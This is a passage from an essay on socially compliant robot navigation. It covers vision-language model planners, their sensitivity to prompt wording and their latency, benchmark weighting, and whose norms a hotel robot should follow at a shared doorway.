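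Researchers could easily test directly whether a model adapts its navigation choices to a country. They could show it the same corridor images twice, change only the country named in the prompt, and count how often it sends the robot to the left. Fang and colleagues told GPT-4o to follow "common social conventions that most people obey daily", without saying where. Guo and colleagues also named no country in the prompt they used to generate their explanations. The closest case that VLM-Social-Nav mentions is LLaDA, but that system adapts self-driving cars to the traffic rules of different regions, which are written down.

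Without this information, a model will default to whatever its training data made most likely. Fang and colleagues work at the National University of Singapore, where Marpally and colleagues found that people tend to pass on the left. Fang and colleagues' path-choosing model learned from images in SCAND, a dataset whose drivers kept to the right. GPT-4o chose the training paths, so the model may not have picked up the drivers' habit, but none of the four staged scenes would have shown whether it did.

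Defenders of these models can fairly reply that every alternative also has a default culture. Sato and Law's cost favours keeping right, and a weight learned from one campus reflects that campus. A language model's training data at least includes descriptions of other customs, and a sentence may be enough to change the model's behaviour if the designer knows which custom to ask for. But she can see the default in a written keep-right term, whereas someone has to test a vision-language model to find its default.

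### Sensitivity to wording

If one sentence can change the side on which the robot passes, other sentences may change things that nobody intended. Xiao and Yamasaki (2026), in *Probing Prompt Design for Socially Compliant Robot Navigation with Vision Language Models*, gave GPT-4o images from a robot's point of view and asked it to choose one of six actions, such as stopping or turning left. They began with a general instruction to plan safe and socially appropriate paths, and then added phrases that had nothing to do with manners:

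| Instruction to GPT-4o | Correct, of 60 images |
| --- | --- |
| None | 33 |
| General instruction only | 30 |
| With "perform competitively against other AI systems" | 30 |
| With "perform competitively against humans" | 36 |
| The same, and explain your reasoning clearly | 38 |

With 60 images, a difference of eight could partly be luck, especially since 38 was the best result among the ten instructions. On a second set of 160 images, the scores ranged only from 80 to 90.

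Small models' results varied much more with the prompt's wording. One small model trained for this task chose correctly in 43 of the 160 images when told to compete with other AI systems, and in 90 when told to compete with its past self. If the researchers trained the model separately for each wording, random variation in training may explain part of the gap. Even so, a designer could hardly have predicted this effect.

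Designers can tune the prompt's wording as they would a cost weight, by trying several versions on test images and keeping the best one unchanged. This works as long as the images resemble the building where the robot will operate, and designers have to repeat the tuning whenever the model changes.

The measure is also rough, because it counts only one action per image as correct. In *E-SocialNav* (Xiao, Song and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o matched the annotators in 45% of 60 images from the same collection, and Anthropic's Claude in 42%. A small model that the researchers trained on the collection reached 55%. One of its errors was to stop where the annotators wanted a slow left turn. Many people would find either action acceptable, and the researchers take such cases as a sign that a universal standard is hard to set. They plan to build a dataset that covers different cultural norms.

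### Delay

Local planners usually update the robot's motion about ten times a second, according to Cai and colleagues, but GPT-4V took about three seconds to answer in VLM-Social-Nav. In that time, a robot moving at 0.28 metres per second and a person walking towards it at 1.34 metres per second get almost five metres closer, so advice about someone four metres away arrives too late. Xiao and colleagues measured about five seconds per answer for GPT-4o and more than eleven for Claude.

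This objection is much weaker now. The planner can keep using the latest answer while it waits for the next, as in Fang and colleagues' system, and smaller models respond faster. *SocialNav-MoE* (Kawabata, Zhang and Xiao, 2025) reports 1.7 answers per second from a model with 5.7 billion parameters, and the small model in E-SocialNav produces 2.4. SocialNav produces more than five paths per second.

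Speed has drawbacks, however. SocialNav and Fang and colleagues' model both ran on servers away from the robot, so a hotel would need a reliable network as well as a fast model. Smaller models may also be the most sensitive to changes in wording.

### Reasons that don't explain the choice

Unlike a costmap, a vision-language model can generate an explanation in plain English. In an example from SocialNav, the model's explanation is that the goal lies ahead to the right, but the robot should go straight because there is a crossing with a green light. A hotel manager could follow this more easily than a list of weights.

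Unlike a weight in a cost function, a model's written reason may play no part in selecting the path. In SocialNav, the network that draws the path receives the model's internal features and not its text, so the robot could take the same path if the explanation were missing. In the answer format that Fang and colleagues gave GPT-4o, the model describes the paths, names its choice and then gives the reason. Language models write from beginning to end, so the stated reason can't have influenced the choice, although the descriptions may have.

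Xiao and Yamasaki's results show that a model can choose much better actions while its stated reasoning barely changes in quality. When given a better prompt, the small model went from 43 correct actions to 90, but the similarity between its reasoning and the annotators' rose only from 0.759 to 0.761, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Someone who read only its reasons would hardly have noticed the improvement.

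The best reply is to limit the harm a bad choice can do and to check the model's choices instead of its reasons. Fang and colleagues' model can only pick among paths that the planner considers free of collisions, so its mistakes should be rude rather than dangerous. The software could also run Okal and Arras's norm tests on the chosen path and reject any path that fails, though the designer would then have to write the tests.

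She can also test the model on examples. If she shows it a hundred photographs of pairs of guests standing together with their phones, and it sends the robot around 70 of the pairs, she knows roughly what to expect in the lobby. But she doesn't know what distinguishes the other 30, and she has no number to change if she disagrees. She can instead add a sentence about phones to the prompt and rerun the hundred photographs, along with the tests for queues and ladders in case the new sentence changed those answers too.

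## Who decides which behaviour is correct

If the model makes the robot detour around 70 of the 100 photographed pairs, the designer can't judge that result without knowing how many pairs the robot should go around, and the photographs don't show that. Every approach needs such a standard. A designer who writes costs or ranks norms supplies it herself, while a learning program gets it from the people who drove the robot or answered the questions.

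### Scores that share the designer's guess

Researchers also need a standard for claiming that one robot is more polite than another. Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues (2023) proposed one in *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*, following a symposium of specialists. They define a socially navigating robot as one that reaches its goals while adapting its behaviour so that the experience of those around it is no worse, or even better. They list eight principles. The robot should be safe, avoid causing annoyance or stress, make its goals easy to understand, be considerate, comply with social norms, anticipate what others will do, and take the initiative when it and a person would otherwise block each other. The eighth principle, contextual appropriateness, determines how much the other seven count in a given situation. For example, a hospital robot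 bringing a doctor an emergency drug can put speed ahead of politeness.

This list is sensible, but it has the same form as a cost function, with seven objectives and weights that somebody has to choose. Francis and colleagues acknowledge that the best way to weight several metrics "remains open". *A short methodological review on social robot navigation benchmarking* examined 85 papers that proposed navigation algorithms between January 2020 and July 2025. Some combined their metrics into a weighted average, and the weights were arbitrary in every case the reviewers found. Of the 69 papers that used metrics, 36 gave no reason for choosing them, and 38 of the 85 used no social metric.

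A robot can also score higher because its designer made the same guess as the people who wrote the test. Suppose two robots compete in the hotel lobby, and neither the designers nor the organisers have asked guests how much room they want. One designer guesses 1.2 metres, and her robot crosses in 25 seconds without coming closer than that to anyone. The other guesses 1.0 metre, and his robot crosses in 22 seconds but spends 6 of them between 1.0 and 1.2 metres from somebody. If the score is the share of the trip spent at least 1.2 metres from everyone, the first robot gets 100% and the second 73%. If the organisers set the limit at 1.0 metre instead, both get 100% and the second robot wins on time.

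Adding a speed score doesn't solve the problem, because whoever sets its weight can decide the winner. If the faster robot scores 100% for speed and the slower one 88%, the slower robot wins under the 1.2-metre limit unless speed counts for more than about 69% of the total.

Francis and colleagues advise researchers to choose such limits to suit the context and to report them, so readers can at least see the guess. They consider reports from people who experience the robot directly the gold standard. But only 16 of the 85 papers in the review surveyed people on the spot, and only 6 of those compared the robot's algorithm with anyone else's.

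The answers also depend on who is asked. Participants at the symposium reported that staff who managed robots every day were the most accepting of errors, followed by robot researchers and then people unfamiliar with robots. Some described robots that had avoided collisions around their developers and then hit visitors, probably because the developers had unconsciously learned to keep their distance. These reports are anecdotal, but they give a hotel good reason not to rely on ratings from its own technicians.

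### What people do, demand and endorse

Even a good survey of comfort can reward the wrong behaviour, because people may be comfortable with an unfair habit that benefits them. Suppose the way to the hotel's lifts leads through a doorway that only one person can use at a time. People give way to managers in suits in 90% of encounters and to housekeepers with trolleys in 30%, no matter who got there first. In private, most staff and guests say that whoever arrives first should go first. The robot now reaches the doorway just after a housekeeper. (The figures are invented, but deference to rank is a familiar habit, and many people object to it.)

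*A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020) defines a norm as an instruction that enough members of a community follow and demand of each other. Queuing in a coffee shop is a norm, because people complain when someone jumps the queue. Putting milk in coffee is only a common preference, because people don't demand it of others. The formal definition uses one number for how strongly people demand the behaviour and another for how widely they follow it.

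Giving way to managers is a norm in this sense if people who don't do it get disapproving looks. But neither number measures whether people think the norm is good. Everyone may step aside, and frown at those who don't, because each person wrongly believes the others approve of the norm. Social scientists call this pluralistic ignorance.

A program that learns from recorded paths has only people's behaviour as evidence. In the maximum-entropy model, if people wait for a manager 90% of the time, going ahead of him costs 2.2 more than waiting. If they wait for a housekeeper 30% of the time, going ahead of her costs 0.85 less than waiting. A robot that minimises these costs waits for the manager and cuts in front of the housekeeper.

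Arnold and Scheutz, in *Understanding the spirit of a norm* (2023), argue that observed behaviour can't show what is obligatory. Someone who waits for a manager may consider it a duty, or may want a good reference. Someone who cuts in front of a housekeeper may be breaking a norm that nobody enforces. An action that never appears in recorded behaviour could be forbidden or just pointless.

### Following local custom

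Custom is the best guide when any choice works as long as everyone makes the same one. Francis and colleagues point out that without a norm there is no reason to prefer the left side or the right, but a robot that follows the local norm avoids conflicts. Following custom also keeps designers from imposing their own manners on a place they hardly know. Even at the doorway, following custom has a practical benefit, because a manager who expects the robot to wait is unlikely to collide with it.

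But the housekeepers would have a machine cutting in front of them all day. The robot would also make the habit look more normal, and later robots would learn it if these trips were added to their training data. Arnold and Scheutz discuss the criticism that norm-following robots can lock in outmoded or oppressive practices. They reply that people who want to change a practice must often rely on norms too. A housekeeper who complains that she was there first, for example, is relying on a norm. But then two norms conflict, and pointing to custom doesn't settle which one the robot should follow.

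*From Learning to Relearning* shows how such a bias can get into a navigation system. It examines a published model that sets the size of each person's private zone from their gender, their distance from the robot and how well they know it. The model never let the robot use its "near" zone with a woman. The program adjusted to people's emotional reactions only by changing the value for how well they knew the robot, so it would never learn to come closer to women, however much they welcomed it. A guide robot in a shopping mall could therefore lose contact with the women it was guiding. The survey of 42 countries gives little support for such a rule, since gender made little difference to the distance people wanted from strangers.

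The paper proposes a second stage of learning after the robot starts work. The robot records its encounters, and a program sorts them into clusters of similar behaviour. The program measures how strongly each cluster is associated with protected characteristics such as gender, age, race or disability. If the association exceeds a threshold, the program raises an alarm or reduces the robot's reward for that behaviour, so the robot learns a different one.

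At the hotel, the encounters in which the robot went first would form a cluster, mostly involving housekeepers. The four characteristics in the paper's case studies don't include job or rank, but if most of the housekeepers are women, the check could still detect the pattern through gender.

A strong association doesn't prove that the treatment is unfair. The paper accepts unequal treatment, such as driving at a different speed near older people, when there is a good reason. The robot might be going ahead of housekeepers only because loaded trolleys are slow. Somebody therefore has to choose the characteristics, the threshold and the acceptable reasons. The robot would also have to record guests' gender or race, and some guests might mind that more than rude treatment. The paper notes that such information is rarely available, and suggests that unusually distinct clusters could prompt a closer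 look when it is missing. It supports the proposal by analysing hypothetical cases, so we don't know how much bias the method would detect in a real building.

### Asking the people affected

The alternative to copying behaviour is to ask people what the robot should do. Malle and colleagues propose doing this in stages. The designers first define the community and the robot's role, and collect the norms people report for each situation. A program then proposes actions in those situations, and people give feedback on the actions. After further rounds, some in virtual reality, the physical robot begins work, and the designers keep updating its norms.

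In a first experiment, 80 people looked at pictures of places such as a library or a restaurant and typed what people are supposed to do there or what they are not allowed to do. The researchers took the ten most common answers of each kind for each of eight places. Of the 80 things people were supposed to do, 70 appeared for only one place, compared with 37 of the 80 prohibitions. A robot that used the same list of norms everywhere would therefore miss most of what people expect of each other. The participants were recruited through an online platform, though, so they could only describe restaurants in general, not the customs of a particular one.

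The wording of the question matters too. If the designer asks the hotel's staff what one is "supposed to do" at the doorway, they might well answer that one steps aside for managers, because people there demand it. To find out what the staff themselves endorse, the designer would have to ask them in private what the robot ought to do. The feedback rounds are a good opportunity for this.

She then has to decide whose answers count. Suppose she asks 100 guests and 10 housekeepers. Sixty guests want the robot to give way to guests and managers but not to housekeepers, and everyone else prefers first come, first served. The 60 guests are a 55% majority, but all 10 housekeepers, who would have to wait for the robot, oppose the rule.

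The designer could instead require a rule to be acceptable to the people who lose out under it. The housekeepers could then reject the guests' proposal. But a manager who has always gone first also loses something under first come, first served, and he might try to reject that. To dismiss his objection, she has to say that losing a privilege doesn't count in the same way as losing one's turn. That judgement about fairness is reasonable, but she can't get it from the survey.

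Even a norm that everyone endorses can produce bad behaviour if the robot applies it too literally. Arnold and Scheutz use the term "spirit of a norm" for the unstated purposes and limits that competent people understand. For example, drivers aren't expected to wait forever at a red light that is broken. In Pittsburgh, a delivery robot stopped in the middle of a lowered kerb at a crossing and blocked a person in a wheelchair who was trying to get off the road. Waiting at a crossing is normally correct, but people waiting there are also expected to leave room for someone who has no other way through. At the hotel doorway, a robot that arrives a second before a paramedic should let the paramedic go first, whatever the rule about taking turns.

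Arnold and Scheutz doubt that a robot can learn which behaviour is correct from observed behaviour or from ratings of pairs of actions. They ask how many comparisons it would take to teach a norm such as "wait for your turn", and whether even a thousand would be enough. They recommend combining learned patterns with explicit reasons that people can question and correct. If a manager tells the robot that a floor is unsafe after a spill, the robot should be able to act on this immediately, without retraining.

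This is a strong argument against learning norms from paths alone. It is weaker against vision-language models, because their training data includes people's explanations and complaints. However, correcting a reason the model gives may not correct its behaviour if that reason played no part in its choice. Arnold and Scheutz describe scenarios, not a working system, so their combination is also unproven.

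### Separate norms for robots

The doorway example has so far assumed that a robot should behave as a person should. *Toward understanding the effects of socially aware robot behavior*, by Roesler and colleagues, reports a survey of researchers and a discussion session that questioned this assumption. The topics included whether robots should follow human social norms or have their own, and whether such behaviour can be programmed or must be learned through interaction with people. Roesler and colleagues note that people in earlier experiments viewed norm-following robots more positively, but each experiment covered only specific scenarios.

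Whether a robot should follow human conventions or norms of its own is a separate question from whether those norms are programmed by hand or learned. Kirby programmed human conventions by hand, but a hotel could also learn a norm that applies only to robots from its guests' reactions. Specialists can help clarify the options, but they are poorly placed to speak for the guests, since the symposium anecdotes suggest that people who work with robots forgive them more easily.

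The argument for separate norms is that the reasons behind a human norm may not apply to a machine. *From Learning to Relearning* argues that even if women want more room around other people, they may not want it around a robot. Similarly, a robot that stands aside for someone loses time but doesn't feel slighted, as a housekeeper might. The hotel could therefore have its robot wait at the doorway for everyone, housekeeper and manager alike. The robot would not have to recognise rank, and the hotel would not have to settle a dispute about human manners to program it.

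But someone is usually waiting for the robot, such as a guest who needs luggage or a housekeeper who needs clean linen, and any delay holds them up too. If someone comes to the doorway every five seconds during the morning rush, and the robot needs an eight-second gap to get through, it will be stuck until the rush is over. The hotel would have to add exceptions for long waits and urgent errands, which would mean deciding again whose time matters most.

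A separate norm for robots also makes sense only if people can learn it. Francis and colleagues cite a study in which a robot demonstrated in advance how it would signal its intentions, which significantly reduced conflicts with people passing it in a hallway. Nurses who meet the same robot every day could easily learn its signals, but a guest staying one night has little chance to. The robot should therefore pass on the same side as people do, because that is where guests will expect it.

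### Principles first, then local custom

The positions can be combined. In Tufts Now's *Building in Guardrails on Robots and AI* (2024), Scheutz suggests starting with the law and larger principles, such as not killing, not stealing and being polite, and then adapting them to the culture and the circumstances. Taylor Olson of Northwestern University gives a reason to start with principles. A system that learns norms only from evidence behaves ethically only if its examples happen to be ethical, so it needs moral guard rails that don't depend on them. Olson also wants developers to test how far their systems depend on getting ethical examples. The hotel could do this by training a copy of its robot on recordings in which everybody cuts in front of housekeepers, and checking whether the copy does the same.

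A rulebook like that of Censi and colleagues is a natural way to write this down. The top rules could forbid the robot from hitting anyone or deciding whose turn it is by rank or gender. Lower rules would cover which side to pass on and how much distance to keep, and each hotel could set these to suit local custom. The robot would then let the housekeeper go first, make the manager wait his turn, and keep to whichever side people use in that building.

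Deciding which rules should override local custom is difficult. "Be polite" is too vague to do so, because local custom largely determines what counts as polite. The rule about turns is precise enough, but it would also overrule a community whose members, including those who end up waiting, sincerely want to give way to their elders or superiors. A hotel that adopts the rule is taking a moral position and should be able to defend it to that community. The hotel can at least make the rule easy to challenge. If the robot cuts in front of a housekeeper, she should be able to find out which rule it followed and who has the authority to change it.
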